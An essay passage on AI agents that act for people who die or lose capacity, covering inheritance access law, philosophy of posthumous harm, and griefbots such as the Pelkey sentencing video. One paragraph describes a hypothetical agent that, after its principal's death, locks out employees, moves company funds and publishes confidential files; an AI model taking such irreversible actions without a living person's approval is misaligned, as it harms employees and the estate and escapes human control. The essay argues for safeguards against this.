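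Some payments should continue even when she is probably dead. If the proxy stopped paying for heating and home insurance in January, burst pipes could cost her heirs far more than the bills. (Whether the proxy still has the authority to pay is a separate matter, and depends on what counts as notice.)

Given these differences, the proxy should probably respond in stages. It would first pause whatever it can easily restart, such as gifts, new subscriptions and replies in Ana's name, while it tries to reach her every way it can. If she doesn't answer, it would contact the people she named for this, one at a time, and tell them only that it can't reach her. It would hand over her records and any unfinished business only when someone produced a death certificate and proof of their appointment, or the equivalent documents for incapacity.

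The proxy should require stronger proof at each stage. If a neighbour writes that Ana has died, the proxy can pause the gift at once, since a mistake would do almost no harm. But the letter shouldn't be enough for a handover, because anyone who wanted access to her accounts could write the same thing. If Ana turns out to be alive, the proxy should be able to restore everything it paused.

A proxy should not take drastic action just because its principal has gone silent. *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, from the advocacy site We Need API Liability, describes a hypothetical case in which a company founder called Alice tells her agent to act if she gives no sign of life for seven days. She dies, and a week later the agent cuts off her employees' access, moves the company's money into a frozen account and publishes confidential files. The agent was right that she was dead and followed her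 instructions, but no living person had considered whether they still made sense. The site proposes that a named, living person should have to approve such actions, and that without one the agent should enter a safe state. This seems right for anything irreversible. It also gives people a reason to name a second contact, because the first may have died too.

### Who gets access

In the United States, the executor's access to Ana's accounts depends largely on the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model law that most states have adopted. It covers *fiduciaries*, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, such as executors, trustees, court-appointed conservators and agents under a power of attorney. It ranks the sources of instructions about a user's digital records:

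1. The user's choice in an online tool that the company provides, such as Google's, if the user can change it at any time.
2. The user's instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record.
3. The company's terms of service. If these don't cover the matter, the act's own defaults apply.

The first two tiers respect what the user chose. But most people never use the tools or mention their accounts in a will, as Flanagan and colleagues note, partly because companies hide the tools deep in their settings. The company's own terms then apply. *Beyond the Grave*, a law review note, describes the case of Ryan Coleman, who died at 24 of unknown causes. His parents wanted the data from his iPhone, partly to find out whether his younger siblings might have the same medical condition. A New York court refused to give them the contents because he had left no will consenting to disclosure,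 so Apple's terms governed.

Accepting the terms is poor evidence of what someone wanted. In a 2017 survey of 2,000 American consumers that the note cites, 91% said they agreed to terms without reading them. An earlier version of the act, from 2014, would have given executors much the same access as the dead user had. Technology companies and privacy groups opposed it, and only Delaware enacted it. Their privacy concern was reasonable, since a mailbox also contains other people's secrets, but it doesn't follow that each company should write the default.

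Even when the executor has a right to the records, the company can decide "at its sole discretion" whether to provide full access, partial access or a copy. A copy of the proxy's notes would help Ana's executor find her subscriptions and the monthly gift, but it wouldn't let the executor run the proxy. The act covers only electronic records and excludes the money in a bank account, so a friend Ana named in an online tool might be able to read the notes but would have no power to spend from her estate. If the friend and the executor are different people, the executor may struggle to get information the estate needs.

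The executor can ask the company to close the account by sending a death certificate and proof of appointment. The model text suggests giving the company up to 60 days to comply, long enough for a task scheduled every Thursday to run another eight or nine times. The company may also refuse the request if it knows of any lawful access to the account after the request arrived. A proxy that kept signing in might therefore give it grounds to refuse.

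Many families skip all this and use the dead person's password. The act bars fiduciaries from using their authority to impersonate the user. Flanagan and colleagues say impersonation is a bad idea even where it is easy, because nobody can tell afterwards who did what, and the person with the password can do anything the owner could. They cite a 2025 news story about a dead congressman whose social media account was used to promote a candidate for his seat.

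They recommend acting openly on the person's behalf. The representative gets a separate credential that names both people, lists what the representative may do, expires on a set date and leaves a log. An existing standard for exchanging login tokens can already carry most of this information, though few companies use it that way, and an OpenID working group is drafting a specification that covers AI agents as well as people. If Ana's executor wanted software to cancel her subscriptions, the software would get its own credential and write as the estate's assistant, and Ana's old login would stop working.

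### Why incapacity is harder to detect

A dead principal sends no messages, but Ana may write to her proxy every day while she is losing the capacity to manage her money. The test based on silence would not detect this, and no registry records the date she lost capacity.

Bucci suggests inferring impairment from changes in someone's behavior, and holding new instructions once the system detects it. The draft doesn't specify who would have the authority to make that judgment. Unless a person makes it, the proposal has the false-alarm problem described earlier.

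The law on access has also been slower to deal with incapacity. When California adopted the model act in 2016, it left out the representatives of living users. According to Schomer's *California fixes its digital asset blind spot* (2025), conservators and agents under a power of attorney had no statute to rely on until January 2025, and could arguably commit a federal offence by logging in with a password they had found. Forty-five other states already had the fuller version. The Beverly Hills Bar Association's *September 2026 Legal Updates* (2026) reports that California's standard power-of-attorney form will list digital assets from January 2027, with a separate box for the contents of messages.

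If Ana's durable power of attorney takes effect only on her incapacity, her grandson must prove she has lost capacity before he can pay a bill. If it takes effect immediately, he can step in without that proof, but he could also misuse the power while she is well. Flanagan and colleagues warn that older people often face pressure to give relatives access to their accounts, which the relatives can then drain. For someone with a trustworthy grandson, the immediate power is probably the better choice, especially if the proxy sends a second person a record of what the grandson does.

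False claims of incapacity are also harder to disprove than false claims of death. Ana can refute a report that she is dead by answering the phone, but if someone says she is no longer competent, her protests may look like confirmation. So when the proxy gets a claim of incapacity, or notices warning signs itself, it should tell Ana and her named contact, ask the contact to go and see her, and delay only large payments that she couldn't get back. It should keep following her everyday instructions until someone with the authority to decide has assessed her.

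## Whether the dead have interests that a proxy can serve

Suppose Ana's executor has proved her death and taken control of her accounts. The proxy still holds years of records about what she wanted, including her hope that the charity would have her money for many more years. If the executor lets the proxy act on that hope, does Ana benefit?

A *posthumous interest* is a person's interest that events after their death could advance or set back. A proxy could go on serving Ana after she dies only if people have such interests. Otherwise, anything it does serves somebody else, even if it follows her wishes closely.

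### Epicurus's puzzle

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it hasn't come while we exist, and once it comes we don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs the argument, which was about dying itself. Applied to what happens afterwards, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only experiences are good or bad for someone in themselves.
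2. Anything else is good or bad for them only if it gives them such experiences.
3. Ana has no experiences after she dies.
4. So nothing that happens after her death, such as the end of her monthly gift, is good or bad for her.

Most critics attack the first premise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray and despise him but are always polite to his face. He never finds out, yet many people think his life is going badly. Anyone who accepts the first premise has to say he is fine as long as his friends keep the secret.

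Rejecting that premise doesn't solve the whole puzzle, because the betrayed man at least exists while his friends betray him. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject. Harm seems to need a victim, and after Ana's death there is no Ana. (The problem assumes that there is no afterlife. If she were watching from heaven, the end of the gift could upset her in the ordinary way.)

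### Harm to the person who was alive

The philosopher Joel Feinberg first suggested that a person's interests outlive them and are the real victims. He gave this up in 1984 because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". He and George Pitcher both settled that year on a simpler answer, that the victim is the person who used to be alive. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, explains Pitcher's version, which has these steps:

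1. An event harms someone if it goes against one of their more important desires or interests.
2. While people are alive, they have such desires about what will happen after they die.
3. A later event can make it true that one of these desires was going to fail.
4. So an event after Ana's death can harm the living Ana, who had the desire.

Pitcher imagines that the philosopher George Berkeley had a son whose inherited condition was bound to kill him young. Pitcher thinks this would have been a misfortune for Berkeley even if Berkeley never knew about it, and even if he died before his son.

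The third premise seems to let the future cause changes in the past. Heathwood replies with the case of Mia, who says today that she has just smoked her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, today's won't have been her last, but the later cigarette won't have changed the past. Hauskeller objects that if the future is open, it isn't yet true that Ana's gift will end, so there is nothing yet that could harm her. Hauskeller also finds it absurd that a writer's life could turn bad when someone destroys his masterpiece after his death, turn good when a copy surfaces 200 years later, and turn bad again once everyone forgets it. Pitcher's defenders can say that the life had one value all along and that people only found out gradually. But the value of Ana's life could then depend on something that happens in a million years, which is hard to believe.

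A more serious problem with the first premise, which Dresser raised about Margo's directive, is that satisfying a wish someone no longer holds may do them no good. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to by then. The wishes of the dead are all like the boy's, because the person no longer has them by the time anyone can satisfy them.

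One reply is that people want many things, such as an evening walk, only if they still want them when the time comes, whereas nobody wants a cremation on that condition. Heathwood answers that the boy might have insisted on the ride even if he later lost interest, and missing it would still seem harmless. Another reply is that the boy, unlike the dead, changed his mind. But we would also ignore his desire if he had lost it through a blow to the head. So Pitcher's defenders still need a convincing explanation of why the lost desires of the dead matter when the boy's doesn't.

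### Partridge's denial

Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that nothing can harm the dead, because "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In steps:

1. An event harms someone only if it makes a difference to their life.
2. Ana's life is complete when she dies, so no later event can make a difference to it.
3. So no later event can harm her.

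The argument depends on what counts as a difference. If only changes in what Ana goes through count, the first premise implies that the man with the treacherous friends is not harmed either, which Partridge accepts. If the success of her plans also counts, the second premise is false, because her plan to support the charity can still fail after her death.

Partridge nevertheless thinks that we can *wrong* the dead, for instance by slandering them. Hauskeller agrees and compares wronging someone to remembering them, which we can do after they have died. Harming them is more like kicking them, which requires them to be there. Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, denies that the dead can even be wronged.

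### Boonin's defence

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) opens with the painter Clyfford Still, who spent most of his career trying to ensure that a single museum would hold his work, or else that nobody would see it. He got his wish about 30 years after his death, for roughly 2,400 pieces. Boonin thinks this was good for Still. Timmerman (2022), in the review *David Boonin*, sets out the argument:

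1. One person can harm another without the victim ever feeling it.
2. If so, frustrating someone's desire harms them.
3. If frustrating a desire harms someone, an act can harm a person after they have died.
4. So an act can harm a person after they have died.

Boonin supports the first premise with the example of a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be faithful. Carol cheats on Bob, and he never finds out or notices any difference. Boonin thinks she harms him. But Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, notes that Carol's broken promise could explain why her act is wrong, whether or not she harmed Bob.

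Bob's case may not support the second premise, because an honest relationship might be good for him in itself, whatever he wants. Some desires also seem too remote to matter. Derek Parfit described meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's own life doesn't seem to go better. Boonin therefore counts only desires for things relevant to the person's own life. Ana's wish for the charity to flourish might fail this test, but her wish for *her* money to do some good would probably pass.

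Critics of the third premise repeat that there is no victim and that the harm would have to travel backwards in time. Boonin answers, much as Pitcher did, that the living person is the victim. He adds that Carol harms Bob the moment she cheats, although no physical cause can cross the distance between them instantly. Timmerman thinks this comparison works but suspects that it might count against the desire theory as a whole. He also thinks Boonin's argument will mainly persuade people who already roughly share Boonin's view about Bob.

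That seems right, and a developer shouldn't build a proxy that assumes either side is correct. Some reasons to honour Ana's wishes don't depend on which side is.

### Three reasons to honour a wish

If Ana has posthumous interests, carrying out her wishes is good for her, even if nobody else knew about them. It would then matter how much she cared. Boonin suggests giving more weight to stronger desires, so a proxy would need to record that Ana had supported her charity for 20 years but mentioned a memorial bench only once. Chan wanted more on what to do when the interests of the dead and the living conflict. In the late eighteenth century, Paris moved bones from its overflowing cemeteries to what became the Catacombs. The dead would probably have objected, but the city needed the space.

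Anyone who made Ana a promise has a reason to keep it, whether or not breaking it would harm her. The promise binds only the people who made it, and only to what they promised. If her grandson promised to keep up the gift, he has a reason to pay that her executor doesn't have. Software probably can't promise anything, but the company behind it can. If the company said on its settings page that the proxy would delete Ana's letters after her death, and she relied on that, the company owes it to her to delete them. Nobody promised her anything about preferences that the proxy only inferred from her shopping.

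Honouring the wishes of the dead also benefits the living, who can then make plans for after their own deaths. Partridge's example is Alfred Nobel, who could set up his prizes because he expected later generations to respect his will. If people ignored the wills of the dead, few would bother to write one. This is the best reason for a proxy to follow formal instructions that people knowingly rely on. It is a weaker reason to follow private hints, and it seems to be no reason at all where nobody would ever discover the breach. Undiscovered breaches are less of a concern with software than with a friend at a deathbed, because a company would probably apply the same rule to thousands of dead customers, and people would find out.

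### Kafka's manuscripts

Franz Kafka had published only a few slim books when he died in 1924. He left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his remaining diaries, letters and manuscripts unread. Brod instead published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* over the next three years.

If frustrated desires harm the dead, Brod probably harmed Kafka by publishing manuscripts that Kafka had asked him in writing, more than once, to burn. Brod's defenders suspect that Kafka was ambivalent, because he gave the job to the friend who most admired his work. But people often choose a close friend as executor, so this is weak evidence.

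Brod didn't break a promise. By his own account, he had told Kafka years earlier that he would refuse to burn his papers, and he thought Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been completely determined to have them destroyed. Brod's decision gave millions of readers three novels, but it also gave writers a reason to destroy embarrassing drafts before they die.

Brod's open refusal is the best part of his defence, because it left Kafka free to ask someone else. A proxy could use the same defence only if it had been equally open. Suppose Ana tells her proxy to delete her diaries when she dies, but the company's policy is to keep anything of historical value. She needs to know that now, while she can still delete them herself, because if the proxy just accepts the order, she will rely on it to delete them.

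People forgive Brod largely because books like *The Trial* are so good, and few diaries have that literary merit. A proxy that followed his example would expose many people's private lives for every masterpiece it saved. If there is real doubt about whether Ana meant the order, a short delay makes sense, because nobody can undo a deletion. The proxy should keep the diaries sealed in the meantime, because letting people read them would also be irreversible.

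### Which wishes the law protects

American law already honours some wishes of the dead and ignores others. Smolensky, in *Rights of the Dead*, notes that the dead often can't marry, divorce or vote, that their executors can't sue for libel, and that their medical privacy largely erodes. Yet courts uphold most wills, burial requests and organ donations, even when the living would prefer otherwise, and they sometimes enforce instructions to destroy property.

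Whether these protections are rights of the dead depends on what a right is. On the *will theory*, only someone who can make choices can have rights, so the law of wills must be for the living. On the *interest theory*, rights protect interests, and some interests (in one's reputation, for example) can survive death. Smolensky prefers the interest theory, partly because judges often speak of the dead as having rights. This is weak evidence, because such talk could be a convenient way to protect the living. *Postmortem Privacy*, a law review article, finds that American courts have said since 1895 that privacy rights end at death, even as the law has protected the privacy of the dead in more and more ways. It argues that the best reasons for this protection concern the living, who care about how others will treat them after death and about their own dead relatives.

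Smolensky also identifies factors that limit posthumous rights, including how important the right is, how long ago the person died, and whether the right conflicts with the interests of the living. So Ana's will has legal force, but most of her preference model doesn't, however accurate it is.

### What she wanted, or what she would want now

Suppose Ana's will created a trust that pays the charity $200 a month, so the trustee clearly has authority to pay. When she died, the charity was teaching adults to read. Five years later, it closes its classes and starts campaigning for a longer school day. The trustee asks the proxy what Ana would want.

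One answer is to follow Ana's last actual wish, to support this charity. If Pitcher is right, the trustee could harm only Ana as she was when alive, and only by frustrating desires she really had. She never had the desires she would have formed in another five years, and it is unclear what those would have been. She might have become a keen campaigner after watching her grandson struggle at school, fallen out with the charity's director, or developed dementia. To decide what Ana would want "had she lived", the proxy would have to pick one of these lives. Its guess would be a weaker basis for action than an instruction, as it is with patients who lose capacity, and anyone who controlled the proxy could use such guesses to redirect her money.

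The case for asking what Ana would want now is that, if she were alive, she would have read the charity's letter and thought about it rather than keep paying out of habit. She chose the charity because she wanted adults to learn to read. Someone who keeps sending it money because of its name could defeat that purpose while claiming to be loyal to her. She may also have expected her trustee to use judgment, as she would have.

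The better approach is to update the facts but leave her values as they were. The proxy should ask what Ana, as she was when she last had capacity, would have said if someone had shown her the charity's letter. This relies only on values she held, and nobody has to imagine how she would have lived another five years. She would probably have moved the money to another reading scheme if she cared about adult literacy, but she might have stayed with the charity if she gave because an old friend had founded it.

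Fixing Ana's values at an earlier date ignores how they might have changed since. If she had been losing interest in literacy and giving more to a hospice each year, she might well have switched completely by now. But it is hard to tell a lasting change from a phase, so it seems better to accept this drawback than to let the proxy keep developing her values for her.

Kafka's case also shows the danger of relying on imagined later approval. If he had lived to see his novels become classics, he might have thanked Brod. But Brod made them famous by disobeying him, and an executor who could appeal to such gratitude could excuse any disobedience that turned out well.

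### Fixed wishes and changing facts

While Ana is alive, her proxy's records go stale mainly because she changes. As Smolensky notes, people can't change their preferences after they die, so an accurate record of her final wishes will stay accurate. But those wishes depended on facts that keep changing. She may have assumed that the charity taught reading, its staff were honest, few other classes existed, the money covered a teacher's time, and her grandson didn't need it.

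Suppose each of these five facts has a 3% chance of becoming false each year, independently of the others. The chance that all five still hold after t years is 0.97^(5t), which is 47% after five years and 5% after 20. These numbers are only illustrative, but a perfectly preserved wish can become a poor guide in this way without anyone changing their mind.

The proxy can look up many of these facts, but it can't find out what Ana would think of them. Because she can no longer complain, it can't tell whether its guesses are right. Her grandson can object, but he may be thinking of his inheritance, and the charity will want to keep receiving the money.

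Errors therefore last longer. Suppose there is a 10% chance the proxy has misunderstood whom Ana would want to support. If she were alive and noticed after two $200 payments, the expected loss would be 0.1 × $400 = $40. If nobody corrects the mistake over five years of monthly payments, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 × $200 = $1,200.

Guesses can also build on one another. If the proxy guesses that Ana would have supported school campaigns and then treats that as fact, its next guess will rest partly on the first. After a few rounds, the money could go to causes she had never heard of, even though each step looked reasonable. The proxy should start every time from her own dated statements and keep its earlier inferences out of the record. It should send the trustee those statements with the news about the charity and let the trustee decide.

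The proxy would have avoided much of this difficulty by asking Ana, when she set up the gift, what she wanted the money to achieve and what should happen if the charity stopped working toward it.

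## Proxies that speak as the dead

Ana's trustee needs only her dated statements, but her grandson may miss talking to her. The proxy has years of her letters and can imitate how she teased him. If he asks it what she would have thought of his new girlfriend, it can answer in a way that sounds just like her, even though she never met the girlfriend.

### Griefbots and generative ghosts

A *griefbot*, or deadbot, is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a dead person. Usually a relative, a friend or a company makes it after the death, from text that the person wrote for other purposes. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) introduced the term *generative ghost* for an AI agent modelled on a dead person that produces new content and may also act in the world. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a griefbot of his father, Fred, that isn't a generative ghost, because it answers questions only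 with exact quotations from the papers Fred left. A generative ghost of Fred could comment on events that happened after his death.

Morris and Brubaker call the equivalent for a living person a generative clone, such as an agent that answers someone's less important email in their style. Ana's proxy is a clone whenever it writes as her. When she dies, the same software becomes a ghost unless someone has designed it to change, even if nobody decided to build one. Morris and Brubaker think designers should plan for this.

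In December 2025, Meta obtained an American patent on a language model that learns from a user's past activity and keeps posting and replying while the user is taking a long break or is dead. Someone who comes back from a break can delete a comment they dislike and apologise for it, which a dead user can't do. After the patent made the news in early 2026, Meta said it had no plans to build the system. Microsoft had patented a chatbot modelled on a specific person about five years earlier.

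### Seven design choices

Morris and Brubaker describe generative ghosts along seven dimensions, which look like this for Ana:

| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | First-party or third-party | Ana makes the ghost herself, or her grandson makes it from her letters |
| Deployment timeline | Before or after death | It already answers her mail, or it starts after the funeral |
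| Anthropomorphism | Reincarnation or representation | "I loved that house", or "Ana loved that house" |
| Multiplicity | One or several | Everyone talks to the same ghost, or her family and her old colleagues get different ones |
| Cutoff date | Static or evolving | It stays as she was at 70, or it develops new interests |
| Embodiment | Virtual or physical | A text chat, or a robot with her voice |
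| Representee | Human or non-human | Ana, or her dog |

It matters who makes a ghost, because people who make their own can test and correct it. The app HereAfter interviews people while they are alive so that relatives can later ask questions and hear their recorded stories. By contrast, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a bot on text messages from her friend Roman after he died in an accident, and released it to the public. His friends and family had mixed reactions. But even someone who made their own proxy may not have agreed to its use as a ghost. Ana set up her proxy to handle her mail, which is poor evidence that she wanted it to talk to people after her funeral.

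A ghost designed as a reincarnation speaks *as* the dead person, while one designed as a representation speaks *about* them. Pronouns are the most obvious sign of the difference, but tense and the ghost's name matter too, since a ghost called "Fredbot" is harder to mistake for a father than one called "Dad".

A ghost can be static, or it can evolve in two ways. It might learn new facts, such as that Ana's grandson has married, or it might develop new traits, as when parents have the ghost of a dead child grow up. New traits can't come from the dead person, so they come from the model's general training and from whoever talks to the ghost. If Ana's ghost learned from her grandson's reactions, it would gradually become the grandmother he most likes to hear from.

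### Christopher Pelkey in court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court and told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends".

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). She had been struggling to write her own statement, and she told NPR that she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025).

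Pelkey left no statement about his own killing, so the evidence for the script was what Wales knew about him and what friends and relatives told the court about his character. The script didn't express her own feelings, since the video was about forgiveness and the family had asked for the maximum sentence. She seems to have honestly tried to work out what he would have said. But this was still a relative's prediction, and relatives often get wrong even the simpler question of what medical treatment someone would want.

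The judge, Todd Lang, said "I love that AI" and called Pelkey's forgiveness obvious and genuine, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one more than the prosecutors had sought. Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* reports that Lang also told the family they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". That qualification is accurate, because Wales was the speaker and the court heard her belief that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas.

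Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable video, and it sent the case back for resentencing.

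The video opened with the figure explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). But the figure also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and nobody could cross-examine it about that. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that "Chris' sentiment does not change". She may well be right about her brother, because even an unreliable video can express a correct guess about his views.

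If Wales had said, "I think Chris would have forgiven you," the court would have had the same information. The likeness added his face and voice, which were moving but gave no further evidence of what he would have thought.

### The interview with Joaquin Oliver

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents began campaigning against gun violence and had an AI avatar of him made. On 4 August 2025, which would have been his 25th birthday, the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with the avatar. When Acosta asked for a solution to gun violence, the avatar recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement.

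Pelkey's video had a script, so it is easy to say whose words it contained. The interview is harder to attribute because Joaquin's parents decided to create the avatar, Acosta chose the questions, and a language model produced the answers. The parents come closest to being the speaker because they put the avatar forward to support a cause. But they may not have known what it would say, so they hadn't necessarily approved each sentence as their own.

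The evidence of Joaquin's wishes was what he had said and written by the age of 17. That might show what he thought about guns as a teenager, but it can't show what policies he would have favoured at 25 or whether he wanted to become a spokesman. The avatar's answer is also so general that a model could have given it for almost any victim. His bereaved parents would have had every right to make the same argument in their own names.

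Campaigning this way also has a practical problem, because an opponent could feed the same posts to another model and get an avatar that argues for arming teachers. Joaquin's parents could say, with good reason, that this wasn't their son. But their evidence would be their own knowledge of him, and the first avatar would add nothing to it.

### Speaking as and speaking about

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether a chatbot speaks as a dead person or about them. At the University of Colorado Boulder, 16 people aged 22 to 50 each chose a dead relative or friend and described that person's personality and way of talking. They then chatted with each version for about 20 minutes, in random order. A researcher pasted their messages into GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds each. Participants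 knew the system was simulated and operated by a researcher.

Conversations usually felt closer when the proxy spoke as the dead person. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Others preferred more distance, and one found the first-person version "almost too real". The third-person version could also be awkward. One man felt uncomfortable when his late grandfather's "representative" introduced itself, because he barely knew this stranger who claimed to speak for his grandfather.

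Participants often ignored the distinction anyway. Several began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

They also cared much more about whether a reply felt right than about whether it was true. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an AI Ghost of a Deceased Loved One* reports that the ghosts sometimes invented facts without spoiling the experience, but that a wrong term of endearment, like "champ", could ruin it. One man lost interest after the ghost used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though it had his stepfather's background right. A woman found the third-person version more like her grandmother, because her grandmother had talked at people in monologues.

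The ghosts were given little more than a short description, and people still felt they were with someone they had lost. So the feeling of presence is very weak evidence that a ghost accurately reflects what the person thought. Ana's proxy would have her letters and would get her endearments right every time, so her grandson would find it more convincing than any ghost in the study, even when it was wrong about the girlfriend.

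The study was a single session with a small group of volunteers, and the ghosts' slow replies may have made them less absorbing than a real product would be.

### The scarf

In *Remember You*, a study of longer use, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a deadbot for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so most hadn't needed a company that specialises in deadbots.

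The users themselves shaped much of how the bots portrayed their relatives. One woman told her bot warm stories about her grandmother and left out anything that might shame the family. Another corrected her father's bot by saying, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also said that she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. A man whose uncle's bot kept forgetting things decided that this was normal for someone his uncle's age.

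One user showed an old photograph to a bot imitating her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told the user to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf round her grandmother's neck instead. The user did not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up, which only her grandmother could have told her.

### Ward's argument about memory

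Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the danger *mnemonic distortion* in a paper published in November 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains it, Ward means a harm to knowledge, in which false statements generated by a bot become part of someone's memory of the dead person. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A griefbot repeats things the person really said, extends their views to new subjects and invents other things outright, all in the same voice.
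2. Users recognise some of the true parts, which makes the unfamiliar parts more believable.
3. Some of the inventions therefore enter their memory of the person.
4. What they then remember comes partly from the software, and it may crowd out what came from the person.

Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you believe the new parts too, and you can't tell which of them the biographer made up. A photograph is safer because it contains no new claims. Users who want only comfort can still be misled, since a son who asks his simulated father about the news comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought.

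The second step, if anything, overstates the case for trusting griefbots. A biographer who gets the familiar parts right has at least done some research, but many of Li and Lan's users had typed in the familiar parts themselves. The bot's correct repetition of them was therefore no reason to trust it about the scarf.

The third step needs more evidence. The woman with the photograph was suspicious of the story, which is different from falsely remembering it, and Li and Lan had no record of what users remembered before they started. The best support comes from *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as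 a control group, and the number hadn't fallen a week later. But that chatbot reinforced wrong answers about a stranger's crime that people had watched once. Memories of a grandmother go back decades and may be harder to change, though a mourner also has many more conversations in which they could change.

Even a fairly accurate bot could invent many details. Suppose Ana's grandson gets 30 replies a week about her life, and 5% of them contain an invented detail. That makes 78 invented details in a year. If he spots four out of five, he will still miss about 16.

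Families also distort each other's memories. A brother may retell a story wrongly for twenty years until everybody remembers his version. Ward accepts that memory is always partly reconstruction, and thinks the particular risk from griefbots depends on how designers build them. But the brother was there, and his sister can tell him he is wrong. If she argues with a griefbot, it will probably apologise and agree with her, whether or not she is right.

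### The case for griefbots

Mourners have long spoken to the dead at gravesides and written them letters, and they also keep old voicemail messages. Psychologists who study *continuing bonds* think that staying connected to someone who has died can be a normal part of grief, and that mourners don't have to cut the tie to recover. Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the dead online*, argue that chatbots could help some people maintain such bonds through what they call habits of intimacy. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead* argues that a relationship with a bot can't truly continue the one with the dead person, but might support the bond.

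A griefbot can also help with things that people never got to say. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that it might be better if her grandmother died. Talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, and it helped even though she knew it wasn't real. Another had tried telling a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what's done is done. A bot is available at any hour, and users can return to the subject as often as they want.

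Grief therapists already use imagined conversations. Robert Neimeyer, interviewed by Scientific American, sometimes asks a patient to imagine sitting beside the dead person, who is now healed of the pain they carried in life. The article's writer had usually told a rather bitter story about his father, but he glimpsed a different one after talking to an AI version of him.

This complicates Ward's argument, because the inaccuracy is part of what helps. Neimeyer's patients are supposed to imagine someone kinder than the person they knew, but they know they are imagining it and can still remember the difficult father afterwards. Someone who keeps the imagined person separate from the real one could probably use a griefbot in much the same way, though it is less clear that people will keep the two separate after two years of daily use.

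Customs for relating to the dead also differ. During the Ghost Festival, many Chinese families burn paper offerings for their ancestors, and Sixth Tone (2025) describes people who now also message a simulated relative and get a reply. Morris and Brubaker point out that Māori see ancestors as guardians who support their descendants. A Western clinician who treated every such conversation as a symptom would misdiagnose many people.

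The main risks to mourners are that they come to depend on the bot or put off adjusting to the loss. Participants in both studies worried about this, though those in Colorado worried mostly about other people. Neither study shows how common these problems are. Li and Lan recruited people online where users discuss digital mourning, so they probably missed many who tried a griefbot once and hated it. The relief that people reported is good evidence that the conversations comforted them, but neither study followed a comparison group of mourners without a bot, so we can't infer much about how they would be doing a year later.

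### Consent, permission and refusal

The case is clearest when the person agreed while alive. Manning and colleagues cite research by Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025) in which people found comfort in the idea of an AI version of them helping others remember them. But agreeing to "a ghost" is too vague. Ana might be happy for one to tell her grandson family stories but appalled at the idea of it endorsing a charity. She would need to say who may talk to it, which of her letters it may use, whether it may say anything new, and who can switch it off.

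Relatives can decide whether to talk to a griefbot, but it is much less clear whether they can consent to one on behalf of the dead person. When a patient can't decide about treatment, someone else has to, but nobody has to create a griefbot. So a relative's belief that "she would have loved this" should carry less weight here than in a hospital, and there should be some evidence for it.

Close relatives should be able to get a public bot of a dead person taken down without having to prove what that person would have wanted. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes the case of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman whom somebody turned into a chatbot on Character.AI without consent. Her family could come across it at any time. Giving every relative a veto over a private griefbot would go too far, because one estranged brother could then stop a widow from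 using hers.

If Ana refuses in advance to let her proxy speak as her after she dies, the proxy should normally respect that. The actor Robin Williams set a similar limit when he restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death. Ana's grandson would lose one kind of comfort, but he would still have her letters, and people who share private thoughts with a proxy need to know that it won't later use those thoughts to impersonate them. The proxy also shouldn't treat Ana's silence on the question as permission to speak as her.

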